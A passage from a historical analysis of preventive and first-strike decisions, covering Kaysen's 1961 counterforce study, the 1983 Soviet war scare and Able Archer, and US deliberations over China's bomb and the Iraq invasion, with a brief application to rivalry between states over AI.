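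The Soviets were most likely to have their missiles on alert in the situation Kaysen had in mind. He proposed the raid as a response to a major defeat on the ground in Europe, when Soviet commanders would have expected drastic American action. In late September Lemnitzer reported to Kennedy that the Soviets would need up to three hours to launch an unfueled missile if its crew was on routine standby, but only five to ten minutes if the missile was fueled and the crew alert. That was less than the fifteen minutes Kaysen allowed between the first bomb and the last. His plan would have worked best as a surprise attack in peacetime, which he was not proposing.

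Western Europe was even more exposed, because most of the Soviet Union's shorter-range missiles could reach it. Kaysen seems to have allowed 25 aim points for these missiles and left them to a later wave of attacks, but the September estimate put about 75 sites in the western Soviet Union alone. The same intelligence that showed how few missiles threatened the United States therefore showed that he had allowed too few aim points for those threatening its allies.

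### How the idea lapsed

Kaysen wrote in 1961 that the raid had "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success." Twenty-five years later, in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he called it a back-of-the-envelope calculation in which "we weren't very confident," and said that he and Rowen had never thought carrying it out was a good idea. His memo came closer to a recommendation than this suggests, since it urged the government to be ready to start a general war with a first strike designed for the occasion. But he argued that the real choice might be between the small raid and SIOP-62. Almost any smaller attack looks attractive compared with one that would kill half the Soviet population, whereas the strike condition compares an attack with waiting, which is a much harder test.

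Two of Kaysen's White House colleagues, Theodore Sorensen and Marcus Raskin, criticized the study. Kaysen accepted that making a plan might make its use more likely, but he thought an enormous war might be more likely if the only plan available was an enormous one.

General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, gave the president a summary on 19 September. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* lists Kennedy's questions for General Thomas Power, the head of SAC. Kennedy asked whether also targeting the Soviet missiles that faced Europe would make the first attack too large to achieve surprise. He also asked whether he could stop an attack if the enemy surrendered, and how vulnerable the United States would be if its bombers took off on a false alarm and had to turn back.

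*New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes the meeting with Power the next day. The brief surviving record does not mention Kaysen's raid. Power did not believe the new estimate of about 20 Soviet launch pads and wanted to resume U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. He said that if general war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the most important Soviet nuclear targets. The record includes no comment from Kennedy on this advice, but he asked his military advisers to find out how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles.

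Lemnitzer replied to the criticisms of SIOP-62 on 11 October. He defended the plan as "far better than anything previously in existence" and promised that its successor would be more flexible. He did not object to striking first, which the existing plan already allowed if a Soviet attack seemed imminent. But he thought American forces were too vulnerable for the United States to launch only a few weapons and hold the rest back. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection of the limited strike. Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline on 17 October, which removed the immediate reason for the study.

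Doubt about the Soviet weapons that might survive was probably the strongest reason not to carry out a first strike. The generals' resistance and the easing of the crisis also helped to end the idea, but the doubt would have remained even if Lemnitzer had liked the plan and Khrushchev had kept his deadline. Burr's judgment that Kennedy and his aides briefly considered a first strike fits the documents better than Schwarz's claim, in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013), that the administration "strongly considered" one.

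### Gilpatric's speech

Four days after Khrushchev dropped the deadline, Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds, according to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*. Even after a Soviet surprise attack, he said, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could hit first. He did not reveal how few Soviet ICBMs the United States had found, but he remarked that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept Soviet boasts.

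Kennedy read the speech in advance, Bundy drafted parts of it, and Rusk made changes. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric said the administration wanted the speech to convince the Soviet Union that the United States would stand firm over Berlin. It also wanted its European allies to build up their conventional forces, so that NATO would not have to choose between surrender and nuclear war. Gilpatric found his talks with the British, Italian and West German defense ministers easier because he could discuss the figures openly.

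Khrushchev, who knew his own missile count, learned from Gilpatric's speech that the Americans no longer believed his bluff. Gilpatric presented American forces as a deterrent that could survive an attack, but Soviet planners could also see that the much larger American force might be able to destroy theirs before they used it.

### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and their discovery that October brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. If he sent them because of the American lead, or because that lead had been made public, then correcting the mistaken belief in a missile gap helped cause the crisis.

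In *Interview with Michel Tatu, 1986*, from the same television archive, the French journalist argued that Khrushchev knew he had too few missiles and wanted to change the balance of forces, while the United States was building 1,000 new Minuteman ICBMs. Fyodor Burlatsky, a former Khrushchev adviser, gave two causes in *Interview with Fyoder Burlatsky, 1987*, the defense of Cuba and a first move towards parity.

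Intelligence on Soviet forces supports the argument about the balance. The Soviet Union already had many shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba, while getting more ICBMs would have taken time. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), a National Intelligence Estimate, reports that the Soviet Union interrupted its deployment of new ICBMs in the summer and fall of 1962, apparently because of technical problems.

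There is also evidence for the other explanations of why Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in April 1961 and was still running a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government. Schwarz stresses the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which, together with American superiority, made Moscow suspect that Washington found a first strike attractive. The American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson connected the Soviet missiles in Cuba with Berlin, where Khrushchev had not got what he wanted. Zelikow's *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives* (2018) discusses the dispute over that view and over a broader claim by Thompson's daughters that Khrushchev hoped the missiles would solve all his problems at once.

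These motives are compatible, because missiles in Cuba could deter an invasion, threaten American cities and strengthen Khrushchev's bargaining position over Berlin. His decision is easier to connect to the imbalance in missiles than to Gilpatric's speech. Khrushchev had known about the imbalance for years, and the Minuteman program would have made it worse even if Gilpatric had said nothing. But he had used boasts to make up for the missiles he lacked, and once the Americans stopped believing him, he had more reason to want real ones within range. The speech probably added to the pressure on him, though the evidence does not show that he would have kept missiles out of Cuba without it.

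### What better information changed

The new intelligence dispelled the false fear of a missile gap, but it also made a first strike look feasible enough to study. Kaysen told WGBH that it made sense to think about the raid partly because analysts had identified very few operational ICBM sites. If the Soviet Union had owned as many launchers as the CIA predicted in 1960, nobody in Washington would have known where to send most of the bombers. The new estimate therefore raised p in the strike model, but not enough to justify a strike when one or two surviving missiles might kill millions of Americans.

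People who disbelieved the new, lower estimate of the Soviet force were no more cautious about striking first than those who believed it. Power thought the force was larger and feared a surprise attack, so he wanted to be ready to fire first. Kaysen believed the estimate and saw a chance to disarm the Soviets. A government could therefore consider a first strike either because it thought its rival was dangerous or because it thought its rival was weak.

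The supposed missile gap also influenced the American missile budget after the government knew the gap did not exist. Kaysen and Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, used the lower estimates to argue that 500 or 600 land-based missiles would be enough. McNamara asked for 1,000. Kaysen thought McNamara was partly responding to Democrats' claims about the missile gap in the 1960 campaign and to an Air Force that wanted many more missiles. The American buildup gave Khrushchev a reason to look for a quick way to catch up.

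American officials still made other mistakes after they learned the true balance. During the Cuban missile crisis Paul Nitze, by then a senior Pentagon official, favored harsher action against Cuba because he expected the Soviet Union to back down before superior American forces. He was right that the United States was stronger, but Soviet troops on the island already had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, and the action he favored could have led them to fire.

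## Soviet fears of an American first strike, 1981–1983

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons and no longer had to bluff about its missiles. But its leaders came to fear that the United States was acquiring the means to destroy most of those weapons in a surprise attack.

Many American officials, meanwhile, thought the Soviet Union was ahead. A November 1983 assessment by the Defense Department and CIA, quoted in *WarGames for real* (2021), credited the Soviets with "some clear advantages" that would last, though they might narrow over ten years. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) finds that the United States in fact led in total warheads and in their ability to survive an attack. But the Soviet buildup of the 1970s had made Americans feel vulnerable, and the buildup the United States began in response alarmed Moscow.

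### Why 7,000 weapons seemed too few

In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a classified report, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board traces the Soviet fear of a first strike to how few Soviet nuclear weapons could escape a surprise attack. No Soviet bombers stood ready to take off at short notice. Only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were usually at sea, and a spy ring inside the US Navy had told Moscow how well the Americans could track them. About 95 percent of the missiles in underground silos, carrying some 4,500 weapons, could launch within minutes, but Soviet leaders would have to give the order before American warheads arrived.

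New radars and satellites gave the Soviets more warning time until NATO began deploying the Pershing II, an American missile based in West Germany, at the end of 1983.

| Attacking missile | Warning before the early 1980s | Warning by the end of 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| American ICBM | About 13 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| Submarine-launched missile | 5 to 15 minutes | A little over 15 minutes |
| Pershing II, by Soviet calculations | – | About 8 minutes |

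Probably no more than three Soviet politicians could authorize a nuclear launch. One was the general secretary. Yuri Andropov, who took that post after Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, was too ill to appear in public by the autumn of 1983. If these men failed to act in time, the missiles would not be launched.

The eight-minute figure was based on a mistaken estimate of the Pershing II's range. Warsaw Pact officials put the range at 2,500 kilometers, but it was actually 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the missile's planned bases.

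*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020) describes a Soviet fear that extended beyond the Pershing II. The Soviets feared that two other new American missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, would be accurate enough to destroy silos and command posts. They also feared that the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield President Ronald Reagan proposed in March 1983, would then stop any surviving missiles the Soviet Union fired back.

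Most of this lay in the future. Reagan guessed that the shield might take twenty years or more, and Warsaw Pact analysts accepted that both sides were still vulnerable in 1983. They worried about how much the American lead would grow. In July 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. Declining states in Fearon's account fear the same outcome.

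Andropov had some reason to expect the balance to shift. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Washington used the arms talks of the 1980s and early 1990s to tip the nuclear balance in its own favor. But a country can lose ground in the nuclear balance and still be far from disarmed. The Board estimated that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its military objectives required. A Soviet planner would have considered that a disaster, but it was still some 1,500 warheads. In 1961, the possibility that one or two missiles would survive had weighed heavily against an American first strike.

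### Operation RYAN

The CIA historian Ben Fischer writes in *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) that the Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise attack. The effort was called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack." By the middle of that year the KGB had told its posts around the world to report on the subject. In May 1982 the heads of the Warsaw Pact's intelligence agencies worked out how they would cooperate on early warning, and Miles thinks this meeting may have been the project's official start. The KGB did not send out a preliminary list of warning signs until February 1983, and then only to some of its foreign posts.

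According to an East German list from November 1984, officers had to look for signs such as unusually full parking lots at government buildings and officials leaving dinners abruptly. Military signs included faster maintenance of nuclear missiles and troops being issued protective suits. Blood drives, inspections of fallout shelters and the closing of museums to evacuate their treasures might mean a government was preparing its population for war. The KGB also planned to look for large transfers of money to neutral countries and the mass slaughter of livestock.

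Most of these things also happen in peacetime. The final list, which the services did not settle until 1986, had 292 items. If each item had an independent 1 percent chance of turning up on an ordinary day for an innocent reason, officers would see about three a day, and only about one day in twenty would have none.

The reporting rules made these fears worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, said that officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. An officer who passed on a rumor was only following orders, but one who held back a true report might be blamed for failing to warn of a surprise attack like Germany's in 1941. The Board believed that anxious leaders demanded more reports, which then made them more anxious.

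It is unclear whether anyone senior trusted RYAN's results. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, considered RYAN a "burdensome waste of time." Gordievsky himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign operations, told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about the project were still to come.

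### The KGB computer model

The KGB also wanted to use a computer to judge whether the United States was becoming strong enough to attack. According to the Board, its specialists developed a model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979. About 200 employees supplied it with data on some 40,000 military, political and economic factors, which the designers chose for their importance in the Second World War. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, reportedly received the results monthly.

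| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power, by definition |
| 70 | A desirable level for the Soviet Union |
| 60 | Enough to be safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's actual score in 1984 |
| 40 | The point below which it would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the Board's report mentions a Soviet "preemptive attack" within a few weeks of that point. Such an attack would have been preventive rather than preemptive, since a decline in Soviet power would have triggered it. But the Board found no sign that the military had tied its plans to the score, or that the Politburo had decided what to do if the score fell too far.

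The model was poorly suited to its purpose. A country's safety from a nuclear first strike depends mainly on how many of its weapons would survive, rather than on the factories and manpower that decided the Second World War. A Soviet Union that scored 35 and had hundreds of missiles hidden at sea would have been safer than one that scored 65 and kept all its missiles in vulnerable silos. The score also didn't show how quickly the Soviet position was changing. Starting from 45, the Soviet Union would have reached 40 in five years if it lost one point a year, but in twenty months if it lost three.

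The Board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Miles's documents make this doubtful, since they show that Warsaw Pact officials were still arguing in 1983 about which data RYAN should use and whether computers could do such work at all. Perhaps the KGB had a working model of the overall balance of power but had not finished its system for detecting an imminent attack. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, think the Board's details about the model probably came from Gordievsky, so they may rest on a single source. But Fischer, in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations*, reports a 1981 KGB estimate that differed drastically from those of the 1970s, which suggests that the KGB had become more pessimistic even if few people trusted the software.

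### Able Archer 83

Soviet forces were meanwhile learning to react faster. Until 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to fire within four hours of an order. This limit fell to three hours by October 1980, before Reagan's election, and to twenty minutes sometime between 1982 and 1985. In August 1981 Brezhnev secretly met each of the other Warsaw Pact leaders in the Crimea to get them to sign an agreement that let Moscow order their forces to war without consulting them. The situations it covered included a Soviet attack to forestall an American one.

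Every autumn NATO held a headquarters exercise, Able Archer, to practice the release of nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet troops invaded West Germany, and NATO eventually answered with an all-out nuclear attack. Some accounts date that year's exercise from 2 to 11 November. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) disputes those dates, citing a US Air Force report, and Miles gives 7 to 11 November.

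Able Archer had new features that year. NATO used different message formats and simulated a step-by-step move from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. In a larger series of maneuvers leading up to the exercise, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. American officials had tried to avoid alarm by keeping Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise.

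The Soviet response, as Jones and colleagues summarize the Board's findings, was larger than in earlier years:

- Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights over the seas around northern Europe.
- From 4 to 10 November the Warsaw Pact suspended all other military flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
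- Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and some forces, which the censored text does not identify, apparently had to be ready within thirty minutes at any hour.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board called this "fortuitous, if ill-informed," because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might be afraid. American agencies did not learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise.

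### How real the scare was

American intelligence agencies at first dismissed the scare. In a special estimate of May 1984, they judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings of war were propaganda. William Casey, the CIA director, took the fear more seriously in a memo to Reagan a month later. He noted that the Soviet Union had stopped using soldiers to bring in the harvest and had converted tractor factories to make tanks. Casey thought these expensive measures made the Soviet fear more believable. Reagan found the memo "really scary." According to the State Department's historians, American officials disagreed significantly about the scare at the time, and their views later changed.

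The Board sided with Casey in 1990, after more than 75 interviews and a review of secret files. It concluded that important Soviet leaders really believed the United States was seeking a superiority that might lead it to attack, and that Washington might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger." Fischer also concluded that the scare was real.

Documents released later support the Board's account of the military alert. In a 1989 memo, Perroots wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The State Department published the memo in 2021 and deleted it from its official history in 2025, and the National Security Archive then put it back online. The Archive also posted a February 1984 article from a confidential Soviet General Staff journal. Its author wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to tell from preparations for a real attack.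 The article is valuable because he was writing for Soviet officers, but he wrote it after the exercise and opened with a line from the defense minister, so he may have been repeating the official position.

Miles thinks the Able Archer exercise never brought the two sides close to war, and he lists Vojtech Mastny among several historians who agree. He argued in War on the Rocks that American documents cannot establish what Soviet leaders believed. East German and Czechoslovak intelligence treated the exercise as routine, and the East Germans knew much of the scenario in advance. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognize an order to fire.

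The behavior of Soviet leaders is Miles's best evidence against the story that Moscow nearly panicked over Able Archer. The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. The Warsaw Pact also lifted its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when a worried commander would have kept it in place. Miles also doubts Gordievsky, the main source for the story. Nobody has found the urgent telegram that Gordievsky remembered, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1983, accused him of inventing such stories to impress the West.

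Miles's sources have gaps too. The KGB's own archives remain largely closed, it and its allies often mistrusted each other, and retired officers had reasons to deny that they had ever panicked. Even so, he has the stronger case about the Politburo in November 1983, while the Board has the stronger case about the air units, whose precautions went beyond those of earlier years. A Soviet holiday partly overlapped with the flight ban, but it does not explain why crews moved nuclear weapons. Commanders may well have prepared for an attack that they and their leaders thought very unlikely. Those preparations would still have been dangerous if Perroots had responded with an alert of his own.

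Both accounts are compatible with the argument of political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long that Soviet worry reflected real American capabilities. The tracking of Soviet submarines, the poor readiness of the bombers and the accuracy of the new missiles all support their argument. In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green asks why the superpowers kept racing in the 1970s if large arsenals had made nuclear advantage meaningless. If Green and Long are right, Soviet leaders saw much of the American lead accurately. They were wrong about particulars, such as the range of the Pershing II, and about whether Washington would use its lead to attack.

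### How a rival's fear can endanger the frontrunner

A Soviet preventive attack would have made little sense in 1983, however fast the American lead was growing. It could not have destroyed enough American weapons to prevent retaliation, so it would have brought on the disaster it was meant to avert. A pre-emptive attack could look more reasonable, because a leader who is sure that missiles are coming can no longer choose peace, so the main danger was a false alarm. A CIA paper on Soviet doctrine, which the National Security Archive published in 2025, describes a strong bias toward striking first once a NATO nuclear attack seemed imminent, and adds that the Pershing II strengthened that incentive.

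Fear of the leader makes a false alarm more convincing. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. An officer who puts the chance of an attack on any given day at one in a million should think an alarm is only about 0.1 percent likely to be real. If years of warnings from headquarters have raised that estimate to one in a thousand, the officer should think the same alarm is about 50 percent likely to be real.

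On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, immediately judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff agreed. Miles takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack. Their expectations mattered a great deal because they had at most 25 minutes after a warning to decide.

A trailing AI power might have more to gain from attacking first than the Soviet Union did. It could hope to set the frontrunner back by sabotaging a few data centers, and it might expect a response short of nuclear war. Overestimating the frontrunner's lead could then be enough to make a preventive attack seem justified. The trailing power might also shorten its procedures for retaliation, for example by letting military hackers act without political approval. They could then mistake a failed training run or a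 power cut for an attack and retaliate.

The frontrunner may not notice the danger, because it knows it isn't planning an attack. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. The Board wanted analysts to consider the harm of being wrong as well as the most likely explanation. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that a rival is only pretending to be afraid, but that ignoring a real fear would do ten times as much harm as taking a fake one seriously. If the smaller harm counts as 1, the expected harm is 2 from ignoring the fear and 0.8 from taking it seriously. By the spring of 1984, some American officials thought it wise to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises, which would have done the United States very little harm even if the Soviet fear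 was an act.

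## Decisions about attacking a weaker rival's nuclear program: China, Iraq and Iran

During the Cold War, each superpower could have retaliated against an attack by doing great damage to the other or its allies, and neither attacked. The United States has also had to decide what to do about nuclear programs in much weaker countries. It let China test a bomb in 1964, invaded Iraq in 2003, and in June 2025 joined Israel in attacking Iran's nuclear sites.

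The United States was clearly far stronger than China, Iraq or Iran, and the important estimates were of how soon each could have a bomb. The political scientist Jack Levy writes that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke a preventive attack if it crosses an important military threshold, and his clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons.

### The wrong route to the Chinese bomb

A country can make a nuclear bomb from plutonium, which it produces in a reactor, or from highly enriched uranium. China began building a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou in 1958 and a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan in 1960. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). The other nuclear powers had all used plutonium in their first bombs, and a simple bomb needs much less plutonium than uranium.

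The Americans had photographed China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou as early as 1959, but they misjudged its capacity. In 1963 officials calculated that it had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Taiwan's intelligence services reported that the plant was already active, but nobody in Washington seems to have believed them. The plant produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

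Analysts meanwhile misidentified a plant at Baotou as a plutonium reactor. A U-2 flying from Taiwan had photographed the heavily guarded complex in March 1963, and it looked like a French plutonium plant. It actually made a uranium compound used in enrichment. The analysts based their forecasts on when they thought the reactor had started up.

| Estimate | Expected date of the first test | Accuracy |
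|---|---|---|
| NIE, December 1960 | Most probably 1963 | About 1 to 2 years too early |
| NIE, April 1962 | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years | Correct but vague |
| Air Force dissent, December 1962 | 1963 or 1964 | Correct |
| Special estimate, July 1963 | Early 1964, or late 1964 to 1965 with normal difficulties | Correct |
| Special estimate, August 1964 | After the end of 1964 | At least 11 weeks too late |

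China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. The July 1963 forecast was right by luck, since it depended on plutonium from Baotou. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, adds that most of the analysts privately expected a later date than the one they agreed to print. By August 1964 they had concluded that the reactor had not started until early that year. They thought China would need at least eighteen months from then to make a bomb, which ruled out a test before mid-1965 unless China had another source of material.

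The same August estimate contained good evidence that the test was close. Satellite photographs showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, in western China, and the analysts concluded the site could be ready in two months. They admitted it would be odd to finish a test site without a bomb to test, but they trusted their plutonium calculation more. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, thought the Chinese would not have built the tower unless a test was near. Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb* says Whiting had also seen a report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October. Two outside nuclear advisers, Albert and Richard Latter, warned the CIA that it was wrong to assume the bomb would use plutonium.

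CIA scientists looked again at the evidence and dropped their objection on 15 October, when they predicted a test within six to eight months. The test took place the next day. The government learned that the bomb contained uranium only after American planes had collected debris from the explosion. The analysts had let an estimate of one ingredient outweigh better evidence, as they had in 1949 when they relied on their count of Soviet ore.

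### Kennedy's options

President Kennedy was more alarmed about China than most of his advisers. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy told the CIA director that the president considered a nuclear China "intolerable." William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. A diary entry from June 1963 in the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) records officials at the White House discussing an "accidental drop" on the facilities.

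Bundy later dismissed all this as talk, but Burr and Richelson found a good deal of planning. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list included sabotage, a blockade, air raids, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, and the use of a small nuclear weapon on one Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, signing for the chiefs, nevertheless called open military force unrealistic. He thought Soviet cooperation might decide whether an air raid led to a wider war or made China quickly give in on the test ban.

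Kennedy sought that cooperation. In July he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

The administration went on planning without him. Taiwan's government offered commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou without being shot down, and said he did not want another operation based on hope, like the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December 1963, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional air raids, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

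The commandos would also have attacked the wrong site. China had made the first nuclear components for its bomb by April 1964, so destroying Baotou after that would probably not have prevented the October test.

### Why Johnson let China test

The State Department planner Robert Johnson wrote the first thorough analysis of what an attack would achieve, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, in April 1964, five months after Kennedy's death. He estimated that a successful attack would stop the Chinese program for "perhaps four to five" years. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again, in worse circumstances. To stop China for longer, it would have to destroy the laboratories, which looked like ordinary buildings from the air, and probably kill the scientists.

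He also doubted that the Americans knew about every site. Small reactors were hard to spot even in good photographs, and two other areas of China looked suspicious. If the United States missed a site and China went on to test a bomb, the United States would have suffered the political damage of an attack without preventing the bomb.

A secret attack seemed more politically feasible than an open one. Robert Johnson thought a hundred commandos from Taiwan might overpower the guards at one plant and damage its key parts before being killed. But the first raid would alert the guards at every other plant, so several teams would have to strike at once. China might retaliate against Taiwan, and the United States would then have to choose between joining a war and abandoning an ally.

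His main argument was that a Chinese bomb did not matter enough to justify an attack. China could not use a few weapons against a country able to destroy it, and he expected its leaders to stay cautious. In the strike model, this means that v, the value of living with the rival's success, is high. To a government looking thirty years ahead, a delay of four or five years would also be worth only about a sixth as much as the permanent success the model assumes.

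Others in the government disagreed. George Rathjens of the arms control agency argued that losing two or three leading cities would hurt the United States much more than China, and that destroying the Chinese program would discourage other countries from building bombs. In October 1964 a Pentagon office warned that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might threaten 100 million American lives. Burr and Richelson judge that the prediction that China would be cautious proved much more accurate than these fears.

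President Johnson's senior advisers met on 15 September 1964 and decided to let China's nuclear test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack. They kept open the possibility of bombing China's nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting. They also wanted to approach Moscow again. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* describes options ranging from a warning to Beijing to a joint preventive attack. Ten days after the meeting, the Soviet ambassador made clear that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted.

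The advisers held back knowing that they were probably giving up their last chance to act before China's test, so the CIA's mistaken forecast does not explain their restraint. The agency's analysts still officially expected no test before 1965, but its director, John McCone, told NATO in mid-September that China would test within sixty days.

Burr and Richelson think the president mainly wanted to avoid a war with China, as he also did in Vietnam. He was running for election that autumn as the candidate of peace. According to FRUS, the State Department's documentary history, the White House canceled a U-2 flight over the test site in October, mainly because an incident might occur in the month before the vote. Since the president would not risk losing a spy plane over China, he was very unlikely to order a bombing.

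### Iraq and a program that had ended

By 2003 the United States had no superpower rival to restrain it, and it had defeated Iraq easily in 1991. The 1991 cease-fire barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. American leaders suspected that Saddam Hussein was breaking the terms, and the United States invaded on 20 March 2003. The government called its policy "preemption," but RAND classes the invasion as preventive.

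After the war it became clear that Iraq had no WMD and no consistent program to make them. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), Debs and Monteiro use the case to argue that the fear of missing a secret program can cause an attack. In their view, American leaders were unsure whether Iraq was building a bomb, and whether they would find out in time if it started.

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 made this uncertainty harder to bear by weakening the government's trust in its intelligence agencies and raising the fear that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. Debs and Monteiro link the invasion to the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as a certainty. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of a secret bomb program but acts as though the program were certain gives the danger ten times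 its proper weight.

Saddam let United Nations inspectors back into Iraq late in 2002, after an absence of almost four years, but their results were ambiguous. Even finding nothing might not have reassured Washington. Suppose, for illustration, that officials thought there was an 80 percent chance of a secret program, and that inspectors had a 50 percent chance of finding one if it existed. If the inspectors found nothing, officials should still have put the chance of a program at about 67 percent. If a longer search had a 90 percent chance of finding any program, finding nothing would have lowered the figure to about 29 percent. More time for inspections could therefore have changed the estimate considerably, and American forces could still have invaded later.

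Saddam made the inspectors' task harder by staying vague about his weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the war, concluded that he wanted to keep Iran, Israel and his opponents at home unsure of what he had. His bluff resembled Khrushchev's, but although he aimed it at his neighbors, it also reached the United States, which was strong enough to overthrow him.

North Korea, unlike Iraq, had a nuclear weapons program, but the United States did not invade it. Debs and Monteiro explain the difference by what the United States stood to lose. North Korea could have used its conventional forces to do terrible damage to the United States and its allies, while American leaders expected to lose fairly little in a war with Iraq. The United States also already had few good military options against North Korea, so a North Korean bomb would restrict it less than an Iraqi one would.

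### Whether the intelligence was a cause or an excuse

Many people think the Bush administration wanted to overthrow Saddam anyway and used the intelligence to sell the war. The political scientist David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro in the same exchange, writes that by the fall of 2002 the United States clearly intended to invade. The new inspections had hardly begun by then, so their findings can't have influenced the decision much.

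Lake also rejects the idea that officials were uncertain. In his view, practically everyone in the administration was wrongly convinced that Iraq was developing WMD. He blames psychological bias for that belief and for an even more damaging error, which was planning to remove Saddam with little thought about what it would take to govern Iraq afterwards. Lake suspects that some officials avoided the question because an honest answer would have weakened public support.

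Debs and Monteiro accept that the administration worked hard to sell the war, and that people can still debate whether WMD were its real motive or a convenient argument. They reply that many politicians outside the administration also supported the invasion, which is hard to explain by the president's private motives. They quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who judged that no responsible reading of the evidence could have concluded that the programs had ceased.

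Lake's account of the timing makes it doubtful that the intelligence convinced the president. But the estimate could have helped cause the war even if he had other reasons for wanting it. Levy notes that leaders' main public argument for the war appealed to popular fears of an Iraqi bomb. If the intelligence agencies had reported that Iraq had probably stopped its nuclear work, the administration would have found it much harder to win over Congress and the public.

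The mistake was equally large under either account. If the purpose of the invasion was to prevent an Iraqi bomb, there was nothing to prevent at the time, and the war would not have been worth it even if it had cost as little as its planners expected. At most, it could have protected against Iraq restarting its nuclear program later.

### Iran

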